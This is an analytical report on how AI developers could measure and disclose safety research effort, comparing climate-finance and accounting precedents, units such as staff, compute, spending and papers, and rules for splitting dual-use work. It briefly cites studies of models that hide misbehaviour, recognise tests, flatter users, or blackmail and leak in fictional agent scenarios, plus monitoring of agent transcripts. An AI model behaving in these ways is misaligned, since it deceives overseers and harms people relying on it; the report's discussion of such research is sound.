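
The markers were meant to show whether a donor took climate into account. Each score applies to a project's whole budget, so it doesn't measure how much the donor spent on climate. An older OECD handbook gives the example of a Swedish grant of about $7.2 million for forest communities in Mali, which scored 1 for both reducing emissions and adapting to climate change. Adding the amounts under both markers would give $14.3 million of climate aid, about twice the size of the grant. The handbook calls the total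 an "upper bound" even when this double counting is removed.

Donors still need to report amounts of climate finance under the UN climate convention, so many start from the markers and apply their own percentages. Most count all of a project that scores 2. For a project that scores 1, the share counted ranges from none to all. The older handbook found no common standard for these percentages and sometimes little evidence for the one a donor chose. Two countries could therefore give identical projects the same score and report different amounts.

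### The EU's climate coefficients

In 2011 the European Commission proposed spending at least 20 percent of the EU's 2014–2020 budget on climate action. To measure this, it counted all spending that it expected to contribute significantly to climate goals, 40 percent of spending that it expected to contribute moderately, and none of the rest. In 2021 it reported that it had met the target, with €216 billion, or 20.1 percent of the budget.

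The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) estimates that climate spending was overstated by at least €72 billion. By its count, about €144 billion, or 13 percent of the budget, was relevant to climate. The auditors used the Commission's three coefficients and, apart from a few corrections such as removing national money, changed only which one they applied to each kind of spending. They call their amounts indicative because choosing a coefficient is still a judgement.

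| Spending | Reported as climate spending (€bn) | Likely overstatement (€bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Farm payments with basic land-management conditions | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Farming in areas with natural constraints | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Village services and local development | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Environmental and climate schemes on farms | 15.7 | 9.4 |
| Rail | 15.3 | 9.2 |
| Organic farming | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Electricity networks | 2.8 | 1.7 |
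| European Social Fund | 5.5 | 1.5 |

These eight items make up €71.5 billion of the overstatement, and agriculture accounts for more than 80 percent of it. The largest item shows how assumptions can inflate reported climate spending. Farmers who break certain rules, some of them about protecting soil, can lose part of their payments. The Commission used 20 percent of the payments as a proxy for the penalty and gave that part a 40 percent coefficient, so it counted 8 percent of a very large budget as climate spending. The auditors found that actual penalties were well below 20 percent and that farmers often received only a warning.

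The village projects fit the label less well. In a sample of 17 projects for basic services, ten concerned local roads and only two had any link to climate. In another audit's sample of 78 local development projects, only one had any link to climate.

The counting was also inconsistent. Rail projects were counted at 100 percent under one EU fund and 40 percent under others. Much of the total was planned or committed money, some of which might never be spent. The Social Fund figure used money actually spent but included member states' own contributions.

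The Commission also changed some coefficients afterwards. It applied the next budget's rules to the old budget for a fund that pays for transport and energy links, which raised the fund's climate contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion. Without the extra €10 billion, the total would have been about 19.2 percent instead of 20.1 percent, just short of the target. The auditors don't claim that the Commission made the change to meet the target, but a reader who saw only the final figure could not have known that meeting it depended on the change.

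The formula also does not account for harm. EU farm emissions had not fallen since 2010, and modelling studies cited by the auditors suggest that they would be 2.5 to 4.2 percent lower without the direct payments, though extra emissions elsewhere would offset some of the reduction. France scores its own budget from –1 to 3 so that harmful spending is identified, and it found 1.7 percent unfavourable. A safety share would likewise miss any harm from safety projects that also advance capabilities.

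The Commission defends its method as cheap and easy to apply, which matters when many programmes and 27 governments have to use it. The Commission had rejected an earlier recommendation to separate spending on reducing emissions from spending on adapting to climate change, because of the paperwork this would create. The auditors found most of the same problems in the rules for 2021–2027, when the target rose to 30 percent.

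Who assigns the scores may matter as much as the scale they use. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* describes reviewers of aid markers as statisticians or consultants who are not responsible for meeting politicians' climate targets. By contrast, the Commission proposed the EU's target, chose most of the coefficients and reported the result.

### From the Greenhouse Gas Protocol to IFRS S2

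At first, companies reported their emissions voluntarily. The World Resources Institute, an environmental think tank, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business group, started work on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol in 1998. They published its corporate standard in 2001 and revised it in 2004. The standard divides a company's emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 is what the company emits itself, scope 2 is emissions from producing the electricity and heat it buys, and scope 3 is emissions from the rest of its value chain, including its suppliers and customers.

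The standard spread because investors asked for the figures. From the early 2000s, CDP, a nonprofit, sent companies a climate questionnaire on investors' behalf, and companies could use the protocol to answer it. In 2017, a task force set up by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, recommended that companies disclose emissions along with their climate risks. The IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting standards used in most of the world outside the United States, created a sustainability board in 2021, and the board issued its climate standard, IFRS S2, in June 2023.

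IFRS S2 requires companies to report all three scopes of emissions and to measure them by the 2004 protocol, unless a regulator or stock exchange requires another method. The standard binds companies only where a government or regulator adopts it. It took 22 years to get from the protocol's first edition to a standard that regulators could enforce. The board's own work took less than two of those years because it could build on the protocol and the task force's work.

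Companies can still choose whether to count emissions by ownership share or by control. A company that owns 40 percent of a refinery run by a partner reports 40 percent of the emissions if it counts by ownership, and may report none if it counts by control. The protocol requires companies to state which approach they use and apply it throughout. AI developers would need a similar rule for chips that belong to a cloud partner.

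Scope 2 has caused more trouble. Suppose a company uses 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity from a grid that emits an average of 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigawatt-hour. Its emissions are 40,000 tonnes by the location-based method, which uses the grid average. If it buys renewable energy certificates for all that electricity, its emissions are zero by the market-based method, even if the purchase leads to no new renewable generation.

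In 2022 Anders Bjørn and colleagues recalculated the scope 2 emissions (those from purchased energy) of companies with climate targets, leaving out renewable energy certificates. Without the certificates, the companies' combined emissions were no longer falling fast enough to limit warming to 1.5°C. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's 2015 guidance already required many companies to publish both a market-based figure, which counts such certificates, and a location-based figure, which uses the average emissions of the local grid. IFRS S2 requires the location-based figure, together with information about any contracts readers need to know about.

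### The EU Taxonomy

The EU Taxonomy is a legal list of economic activities with tests for whether each is environmentally sustainable. The European Commission proposed it in 2018, and it became law in 2020. A group of experts from business, finance, universities and civil society drafted the early criteria. Reporting against it became mandatory in 2022 for large companies that already had to publish sustainability information.

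Under the EU Taxonomy, a company reports the percentage of its turnover that comes from qualifying activities and the percentages of its capital and operating spending that go to them. An activity is "eligible" if it is on the taxonomy's list. It is "aligned" only if it also meets the technical criteria, does no significant harm to the EU's other environmental goals and respects minimum social safeguards.

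Suppose a company has a turnover of €1 billion, of which €800 million comes from cement. Making cement is on the list, but only one plant, with €100 million of sales, meets the emissions limit. The company is 80 percent eligible and at most 10 percent aligned. The eligible share does not measure how green the company is, but most companies had to publish only that figure in the first year of reporting.

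The turnover share shows what the company sells now, and the capital spending share shows where it is heading. If the cement company spends most of this year's investment on a cleaner kiln, its capital share could be 60 percent while its turnover share stays at 10. The operating share is the easiest to misread, because its total includes only some operating costs, mainly R&D that the company hasn't recorded as an asset, building renovation, short-term leases, maintenance and repair. In July 2025, after complaints about the cost of reporting, the Commission adopted changes that let companies skip the detailed assessment of activities worth less than 10 percent of a total.

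The technical criteria leave much less to the company's judgement than a 40 percent coefficient does. But when the European Court of Auditors asked the Commission to build the same criteria fully into its own climate tracking, the Commission agreed only in part. It replied that the Taxonomy would change over time, making a stable series impossible, and that the necessary detailed information wasn't available. Those objections are fair, though companies subject to the law could have made them too.

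### R&D in company accounts

Company accounts contain the oldest compulsory figure for research effort. US companies could once choose whether to record R&D as a cost or as an asset. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, created in 1973, ended that choice with its second standard, issued in October 1974. It required companies to record nearly all R&D as a cost in the year they incurred it, because its benefits were uncertain, and to disclose the total. The international standard, IAS 38, dates from 1998 and replaced a 1978 rule. Companies comply because securities regulators and company law require audited accounts that follow these rules.

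Neither standard requires companies to break down the total by purpose, so Anthropic's prospectus can meet the accounting rules without a separate figure for safety R&D. Starting with their 2027 accounts, most listed US companies must show how much of an expense such as R&D consists of employees' pay, depreciation and a few other items. A listed frontier developer would then disclose what it pays its research staff, but not whether they worked on safety or capabilities. Rented compute would probably be grouped with the remaining costs.

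Even total R&D expense isn't always comparable between companies. IAS 38 requires companies to record development costs as an asset rather than an expense once a project meets six conditions, including technical feasibility and a probable economic benefit. Suppose two companies each spend €100 million on R&D, and only one judges that some of its work, costing €40 million, meets the conditions. That company reports an R&D expense of €60 million for the year, and the other reports €100 million. Earnings targets can also affect how much research companies do. In a 2005 survey by the economists John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, 80 percent of financial executives said they would cut discretionary spending such as R&D and advertising to meet an earnings target.

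### What carries over to AI safety

The bookkeeping rules would apply to AI safety research almost unchanged. The FTE formula would work for an engineer who spends a day a week on safeguards, and it would let Anthropic count safety staff spread across every team. Recording blanks separately from zeros would show how much of a company's research nobody had classified. Separating planned from actual spending would distinguish Anthropic's figure for compute used in one week from OpenAI's promise of future compute.

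The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is a good model for reporting total research effort, because chip time, like carbon dioxide, can be measured without judging anyone's intentions. Whether research counts as safety research depends on its purpose, so the Protocol is a poor model for reporting safety's share of the total. The closest precedents for that are the Frascati Manual and the Rio markers, which also depend on judgements about purpose.

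Those judgements seem to be more reliable when little depends on them. The Rio markers gave a rough but useful picture of donors' priorities, but the same idea produced a misleading number once the Commission had a 20 percent target to meet. This is a reason for AI companies to report for a few years before anyone sets a minimum, so that a sudden jump in reported safety work would be easy to see. But companies might not bother to report without a minimum.

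Because there are few frontier developers, they could settle their definitions in months, whereas the OECD needed consensus among governments. But having so few companies also removes a protection that official statistics rely on. Statistics offices publish totals for whole industries and withhold any that would expose a single company, which makes it easier for companies to answer honestly. A total for five developers would hide much less. Errors would also matter more, because a single company hardly affects a country's R&D total but would account for a fifth of the total for five developers of similar size.

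The larger difference is how quickly AI changes. Thirteen years passed between the sixth and seventh editions of the Frascati Manual. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and the Singapore Consensus changed its research areas within 15 months. A standard revised every decade would be out of date for most of that time, but revising it every year would cause the problem that the Commission raised about the Taxonomy. Companies could keep project-level records and recalculate earlier years when the standard changes, which is more practical for five firms with detailed computer logs than for 27 governments paying millions of farmers.

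These standards spread because of outside pressure, not because they were well designed. Donor governments had to answer to the OECD committee they belonged to, investors kept asking about emissions, and listed companies couldn't sell shares without publishing accounts. The OECD could also maintain a standard for AI safety, but it has no comparable power over AI companies. The nearest equivalent is the stock market, but so far only one standalone frontier developer is subject to its requirements.

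## Choosing the unit: staff, money, compute or output

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol measures emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but research has no natural unit. The Frascati Manual measures R&D in both people and money. An AI developer could also count compute, or finished work such as published papers. Each unit can give a different figure for the share of research that goes to safety, even for the same company in the same year.

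### One company, six safety shares

Suppose a developer has 4,000 staff. Half work in R&D, and 160 of those work on safety. R&D costs $10 billion a year, with $8 billion going to compute and $2 billion to staff, at $1 million each. Safety research uses $240 million of the research compute. Another $800 million of compute, which the company counts outside R&D, runs systems that monitor the activity of customers and the company's own AI agents. The company's compute costs $16 billion in total. Last year it published 200 papers, 60 of them on safety.

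| Total | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 160 ÷ 4,000 | 4% |
| R&D staff | 160 ÷ 2,000 | 8% |
| Research compute | $240 million ÷ $8 billion | 3% |
| R&D spending | ($160 million + $240 million) ÷ $10 billion | 4% |
| All compute, counting monitoring as safety | ($240 million + $800 million) ÷ $16 billion | 6.5% |
| Published papers | 60 ÷ 200 | 30% |

All six figures are accurate. The company would probably advertise the 30 percent, and a critic would quote the 3 percent. The two figures of 4 percent match only by coincidence.

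Safety's share of R&D staff is much higher than its share of research compute because each safety researcher uses $1.5 million of compute a year, while other R&D employees average about $4.2 million. Safety researchers may not need more, since Anthropic says safety research usually takes less compute than training very large models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Or the company may keep refusing the safety team's requests for chips, as Kahn's sources said OpenAI did. An outsider who sees the two shares has reason to ask about the difference, but can't tell from them which explanation is right.

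The treatment of monitoring matters even more. Leaving it out would cut safety's share of all compute from 6.5 to 1.5 percent. Suppose half of the monitoring covers the company's own research agents, and the company reclassifies that half as safety research within R&D. Safety's share of research compute would rise from 3 to 7.6 percent, although the chips would be doing the same work. Anthropic's 6 percent seems to be mostly research, since Infobae's examples of safety work are alignment, interpretability and evaluations.

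### What companies could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes 14 metrics and rates how feasible each one is. The metrics are meant to show how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. Four of them record the staff, compute or money that goes into research. None of the 14 measures safety effort, so using them for that purpose goes beyond what the paper proposes.

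| Metric | Feasibility rating | A limit the paper states | What safety reporting would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount by team | Moderate to high | Numbers also change with funding, hiring conditions and strategy | Part-time safety work in other teams |
| Researchers' time by activity | Moderate | Software can't see someone thinking away from the screen | The purpose of each activity |
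| Distribution of compute | Moderate to high | Companies may sort the same work differently | A safety label for each job |
| Compute as a share of R&D spending (the capital share) | High | It also rises with bigger training runs or dearer chips | A separate calculation for safety research |

Headcount by team is the easiest unit to apply across companies, because personnel departments already know who belongs to which team. Chan and colleagues leave sales, legal and other business staff out of the total, as well as people who build products on top of existing models. Under their rule, the figure for the invented company is 8 percent instead of 4.

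Their compute categories adapt less well to safety reporting because they follow the stages of building and using a model, as do those IFP wants companies to publish, and don't separate out safety work. The paper suggests that software could label each job submitted to a computing cluster. The same software could record whether a job was for safety, but that label would depend on why someone ran the job, which is harder to detect than what the job does. A company that can easily report its compute by stage may therefore find it much harder to report it by purpose.

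The time metric would supply the hours needed to count part-time safety work in FTEs. If 300 engineers at the invented company each spent a fifth of their time on safeguards, counting that time would raise safety's share of R&D staff from 8 to 11 percent. Chan and colleagues imagine software that monitors researchers' screens and uses AI to classify their work. Employees might reasonably object, and a twice-yearly estimate from each team leader would probably be accurate enough for a published total.

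### Headcount when agents do research

Headcount is the easiest of the four units to understand, but it becomes less informative as AI systems do more of the research. According to Mint, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" meant the model could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. A staff count would omit the roughly 30,000 agents that were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

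Anthropic has described a safety project that shows how large the omission could be. In an experiment published in April 2026, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much each method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute.

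At the invented company's pay, two researchers cost about $38,000 for a week. A headcount would record two person-weeks for the human attempt, but for the agents' attempt it would record only the time of the people who set the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents would barely affect the compute total either, since their $18,000 is less than 0.01% of the $240 million spent on safety compute. The agents' attempt was more successful and probably cheaper, so a company that got better at this kind of research could report less effort while learning more.

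The experiment is only one case, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. People still had to choose the question and decide what counted as success. If that remains the hard part, the number of people doing it will still matter. Chan and colleagues similarly note that human work may become more valuable until automation is complete, because AI makes each researcher more productive. They also treat headcount as a sign of how much research people can oversee. Headcount indicates whether anyone is available to read the transcripts that monitoring systems flag. Mint reports that one such system at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and about 50 of the most serious reach a human.

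A company might try to correct its headcount by multiplying it by the productivity gain from AI, but nobody has a reliable multiplier. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's newest model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is sceptical because its author would expect much faster progress from a real fourfold gain. The author guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would double the overall pace of AI progress, whereas Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take a gain about ten times larger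 than the one it observed.

The multiplier may also differ between teams. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research could be harder to speed up because its progress is harder to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour. Suppose AI makes capabilities researchers four times as productive and safety researchers twice as productive. At the invented company, the 160 safety researchers then do the work of 320, and the other 1,840 do the work of 7,360. Safety is still 8 percent of the R&D staff but only 4.2 percent of the effective labour. Anthropic's figures suggest the difference might go the other way, since safety took a larger share of compute in AI-driven research than in research overall. The GovAI paper recommends asking staff in each team how much AI speeds up their work. That takes little effort and would at least show whether the gap was widening, although people's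 estimates of their own productivity are subjective.

### Compute

Unlike headcount, compute includes the work of AI agents. Companies also already track it closely, because they have to reserve chips months ahead for a large training run. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

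Ease of measurement is a doubtful reason for choosing a unit, though. Epoch AI criticises forecasts of automated AI research for relying on easily measured quantities, such as compute, when the question is how close AI is to doing the research. Safety reporting could make the same mistake, since repeating a standard test thousands of times would raise the reported compute but add little knowledge.

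Companies use several kinds of chip, so hours need converting before anyone can add them up. Dean and Larsen would convert them all into hours on one standard chip, such as Nvidia's H100, and publish the conversion rates. Without conversion, a company that gave its safety team only outdated hardware would appear to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety than it does. For example, if everyone else's chips were three times as fast as the safety team's, a safety team with 3 percent of the computing power would have 8.5 percent of the chip-hours.

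A company's total compute also depends on whether idle chips are counted. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7 percent of a company's compute is spare, broken or not yet switched on, and they would report it separately. If the invented company had the same idle share and left it out of the total, safety and monitoring would account for 7 percent of its compute instead of 6.5 percent.

The larger weakness is that some research needs very little compute. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which is sensible for a rule meant to slow capabilities research by limiting compute, but not for counting safety effort. If 20 of the invented company's safety researchers worked on theory, for example on whether winning debates makes a model honest, they would make up 1 percent of R&D staff but use almost 0 percent of research compute. A company that wanted to raise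 safety's share of compute would have a reason to move them to work that used more of it. Running the same safety experiments or monitoring with less compute would also lower that share.

### Money

Money can combine people and compute in one figure. The safety share of R&D spending is an average of the staff share and the compute share, weighted by the capital share. If *k* is the capital share and safety researchers cost the same as other R&D staff, then:

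safety share of spending = *k* × compute share + (1 − *k*) × staff share

The hypothetical company spends 80 percent of its R&D budget on compute. Safety receives 3 percent of the compute spending and 8 percent of the rest, so its share of total R&D spending is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4 percent.

The main advantage of using money as the unit is that safety's share stays steady when a company replaces people with agents. Suppose 40 safety researchers leave, and the company spends the $40 million it saves on agents that do the same work. Safety falls from 8 to 6.1 percent of R&D staff and rises from 3 to 3.5 percent of research compute, but stays at 4 percent of R&D spending. Someone who saw only the staff figure would conclude that the company had cut safety research, while someone who saw only the compute figure would think it had expanded it.

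Safety's share of spending can still change for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. If the company's compute spending quadrupled next year, roughly as fast as Anthropic's has been growing, and its staff stayed the same, compute would rise from 80 to 94 percent of its spending. Safety's share of spending would then fall from 4 to 3.3 percent, even though safety had the same shares of staff and compute as before. If instead new share awards doubled the average cost of an R&D employee to $2 million, safety's share of spending would rise to 4.7 percent.

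Chan and colleagues give the capital share the highest feasibility rating of the four because companies already track R&D spending for their budgets and taxes, and separating compute from pay is ordinary accounting. The accounts record who was paid and how many chips a team used, but they can produce a safety figure only if someone has already sorted staff and computing jobs into safety and other work. Spending figures also usually become public later than the other input figures because companies close their books every quarter or year, while computer logs could support a disclosure every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen suggest.

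### Papers and other output

Staff, money and compute are all inputs. Finished work is closer to what people want from safety research, and outsiders can read papers. But a company chooses what to publish. The invented company's safety research uses 3 percent of its research compute and produces 30 percent of its papers, probably because rivals can do less with a paper on detecting deception than with one on training a better model.

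Companies used to be more open about capabilities research. Fist and colleagues point out that in 2020 OpenAI published the architecture, training recipe and data of its language model GPT-3, and that in 2022 Google published detailed results on how capabilities grow with compute and data. They want companies to be that open again. The decline in openness has probably raised the safety share of published papers without any increase in safety research. If the invented company stopped publishing half of its 140 papers on other subjects, safety would rise from 30 to 46 percent of its published output (60 of 130 papers).

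Counting internal work as well would lower the figure. If the company's researchers also wrote 420 private reports, 20 of them on safety, then safety would make up 80 of 620 pieces of work, or 13 percent. Outsiders can't do this calculation because they don't know how many private reports exist. Even the company might struggle to do it, because one team may write up a year's work in a single report while another writes a short note every week.

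Agents could soon make paper counts an even weaker measure. If a small automated study costs about $18,000 in compute, the company could run 100 studies for $1.8 million, less than 1 percent of what it spends on safety compute. Publishing them all would raise safety's share of its papers from 30 percent (60 of 200) to 53 percent (160 of 300). Some of the studies might be good, but a count weights trivial and important results equally.

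A better output measure would record progress. For capabilities, Chan and colleagues propose tracking how much less compute a model needs each year to reach a given test score. Safety research has no equally clear measure. If a model misbehaves less often in tests, it might have become safer, or it might only have learned to recognise the tests. Papers are still useful for judging the quality of particular research and seeing which topics a company is willing to discuss, but they are a poor way to estimate how much effort it makes.

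### A headline number or several pairs

A single number is easier to remember, and a legal minimum is hard to set without one. The safety share of R&D spending would probably be the best single measure for a regulator, because it includes both people and AI agents and isn't affected by exchanging one for the other. However, very different companies can have the same share.

A second company with the same R&D budget might have only 20 safety researchers, who use $380 million of compute between them. Its safety share of R&D spending would also be 4 percent, but safety would make up 1 percent of its R&D staff and 4.75 percent of its research compute, and each safety researcher would use $19 million of compute instead of $1.5 million. The company may have automated its safety research very successfully, or it may have labelled one large training run as safety work, but a reader who saw only the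 4 percent figure would have no reason to ask which.

A small set of pairs would give readers this information, with each safety amount next to the total it belongs to. The invented company could publish three:

- 160 safety FTEs, out of 2,000 in R&D
- $240 million of compute for safety research, out of $8 billion for all research
- $800 million of compute for monitoring, out of $16 billion for the whole company

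Readers could work out the staff and compute shares, and could estimate the spending share if the company also published its R&D pay bill. A company that didn't want rivals to learn its total compute could publish percentages instead, as long as it said what each was a percentage of.

Publishing several figures has drawbacks too. A company can advertise whichever one flatters it, and journalists can confuse them, as they did with Anthropic's two percentages. But an amount given with its total, such as "$240 million out of $8 billion", is harder to misquote. Amounts also show scale, which percentages do not. A company one-tenth the size that gave safety 10 percent of its research compute would spend $80 million, a third of what the invented company spends at 3 percent. A regulator comparing priorities would care more about the percentages, while a funder looking for neglected research would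 care more about the dollars.

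## Dividing dual-use work between safety and capabilities

The invented company's 4 percent safety share covers only the $400 million it spends on research done purely for safety. If another $1 billion of its $10 billion R&D budget goes to dual-use work, counting all of that work as safety research would raise the share to 14 percent.

### Safety work that improves products

Training a model on human preferences is the clearest case of dual-use work. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, people preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on their feedback, to a model 100 times larger without that training. The extra training used less than 2 percent of GPT-3's training compute, and customers on average preferred the result. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reported better scores on almost all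 language tests. Both companies presented this training as alignment research.

The overlap comes partly from how people define alignment. *Alignment and capabilities*, a forum post, points out that if alignment means doing what the programmer intends, a chess program that wins more games is both better aligned and more capable.

Interpretability research helps products less directly. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes H3, a model design from December 2022 that drew on interpretability work and could handle longer texts than the standard transformer. H3 did not replace the transformer, so it is weak evidence that interpretability speeds up frontier model development. But *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey, calls for turning findings about models' inner workings into better training algorithms. The Federation of American Scientists'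 *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues that understanding models would lead more organisations to adopt them.

Evaluations can also serve both purposes. Safety teams can use a test of whether a model can break into computer systems to detect a danger, and engineers can use the same test to see which skills need more training. The purpose of a published test can change too. The creators of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, hoped it would support experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than people do, but *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure capability.

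Some safety work makes the product worse. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that later safety training reversed this but weakened the model's reasoning. Preference training also has mixed effects, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which it weakened translation and reading comprehension. A company can more credibly call a project safety work if the project made the product worse, though customers may also want a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests.

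### The Safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything separate from capability. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They combined these into one capabilities score per model, using the weighted combination of tests that best separated the models. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation between them. They then measured how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 1 means the same order, –1 the reverse order and 0 no relationship. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

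The table shows some of the results. Ren and colleagues oriented every test so that a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly; researchers use it to study supervision of strong models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
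| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| TAP | Resists automatically written prompts that try to get round its safety training | –0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | –0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | –0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated highly with capabilities. The results were similar for training compute, so a developer could raise its score on many safety tests just by training a larger model. Plausible arguments predicted poorly which tests would correlate with capabilities. Older tests of resistance to misleading text correlated highly, while tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat safety training, did not.

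The choice of metric alone can make the difference. A well-calibrated model knows how often it is right, so it is correct on 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence. If *c* is a model's confidence and *p* is how often it is right at that confidence, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages two terms:

Brier score = (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. Lower scores are better, so a model that is always certain and right 90 percent of the time scores better (0.10) than one that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time (0.24), even though the first is overconfident and the second is perfectly calibrated. Across models, the Brier score therefore mostly tracks accuracy (0.96), while a measure using only the first term barely does (0.20).

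The study is a good reason not to count the cost of training a larger model as safety research just because the model's safety scores rose. It is much less useful for classifying individual projects, because its correlations compare whole models. A team might find a way to make a model more truthful without making it more capable, even though truthfulness and capability usually rise together. To check for this, the company would have to test the same model before and after the change, as *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) does when it defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance caused by safety training. Ren and colleagues also left out transparency research because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their method doesn't cover most interpretability spending.

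*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, warns that the correlations may change as models improve. TruthfulQA, for example, seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models. A reader added that correlation doesn't measure the size of the gain. If every model scores between 50 and 51 percent on a safety test, their ranking could match their capability ranking perfectly, but the gain would be too small for a company to advertise.

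### What later studies found

Later work mostly confirms that scores on some safety tests vary with capability, while scores on others don't. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability scores than to each other, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they refuse harmless ones, measured something distinct from capability.

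Several studies support the distinction Ren and colleagues cautiously drew between what a model knows and how it tends to behave. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested 27 models for accuracy and for honesty, meaning whether a model under pressure states what it believes. The correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy but –0.60 for honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to choose dangerous actions, found almost no correlation between general capability and safety (0.10).

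Capability can also make a model look safer without making it more careful. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) compared 18 open models planning physical tasks and found that a model's rate of safe plans was roughly the share of plans that would work multiplied by the share that showed safe intentions. If the share with safe intentions stayed at 50 percent, raising the share that would work from 10 to 90 percent would raise the rate of safe plans from 5 to 45 percent. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, found that models better at following instructions were generally safer, even with failed runs excluded.

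The strongest challenge is that such correlations may not be stable. Wang and colleagues tested agents on up to 22 models. Capability correlated with success at ordinary tasks (0.60), but more capable models did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (–0.44). When they added more models, the second correlation shrank to –0.16, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests also disappeared, going from –0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18.

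Companies therefore shouldn't use a benchmark's correlation with capability to decide how much of a project counts as safety. A company could change the answer by choosing different models to compare. The correlations are more useful for choosing tests. For example, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' code to look for safety benchmarks that capability doesn't drive.

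### Six apportionment rules

The AI Futures Project's publication rule would avoid the need to classify research, but anyone reporting a safety share needs a rule for dividing dual-use work between safety and capabilities. The table applies six such rules to the invented company.

| Rule | Dual-use spending counted | Total safety effort | Safety share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude dual-use work | None | $400 million | 4% |
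| Count it all | $1,000 million | $1,400 million | 14% |
| Primary purpose | $300 million, from projects mainly for safety | $700 million | 7% |
| Recorded staff time | $200 million, because staff record 20% of their hours as safety | $600 million | 6% |
| Fixed coefficient | $500 million, at 50% | $900 million | 9% |
| Incremental cost | $100 million that the company would not otherwise have spent | $500 million | 5% |

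A regulator who distrusted companies' labels would probably exclude dual-use work. Ren and colleagues come close to this when they define safety research as goals "empirically separable" from general capability gains. Excluding this work denies companies credit for adding a safety label to a product project, but it also gives them a reason to hide product uses or not look for them. If engineers found that a $50 million interpretability project also helped them debug the product, the safety share would fall to 3.5 percent, even though the research was the same.

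Counting all dual-use work as safety suits a company that wants to report the largest figure, and Anthropic's statement that safety is part of every key team leans toward this approach. This rule is also the easiest to game, because a company can claim some safety benefit for almost any AI project. If the invented company claimed one for another $1 billion of its capabilities research, its reported safety share would rise from 14 to 24 percent.

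The primary-purpose test, which the Frascati Manual uses for pilot plants, would be the most familiar option for statisticians. Anthropic's compute disclosure seems to use a similar test and count ties as capabilities. A company can game this test by redrawing project boundaries. For example, it could merge a $100 million safety project with $90 million of capabilities work and describe the result as mainly for safety, which would raise its reported safety share from 7 to 7.9 percent. A standard could limit this by capping project size and requiring companies to keep the same boundaries for a full year.

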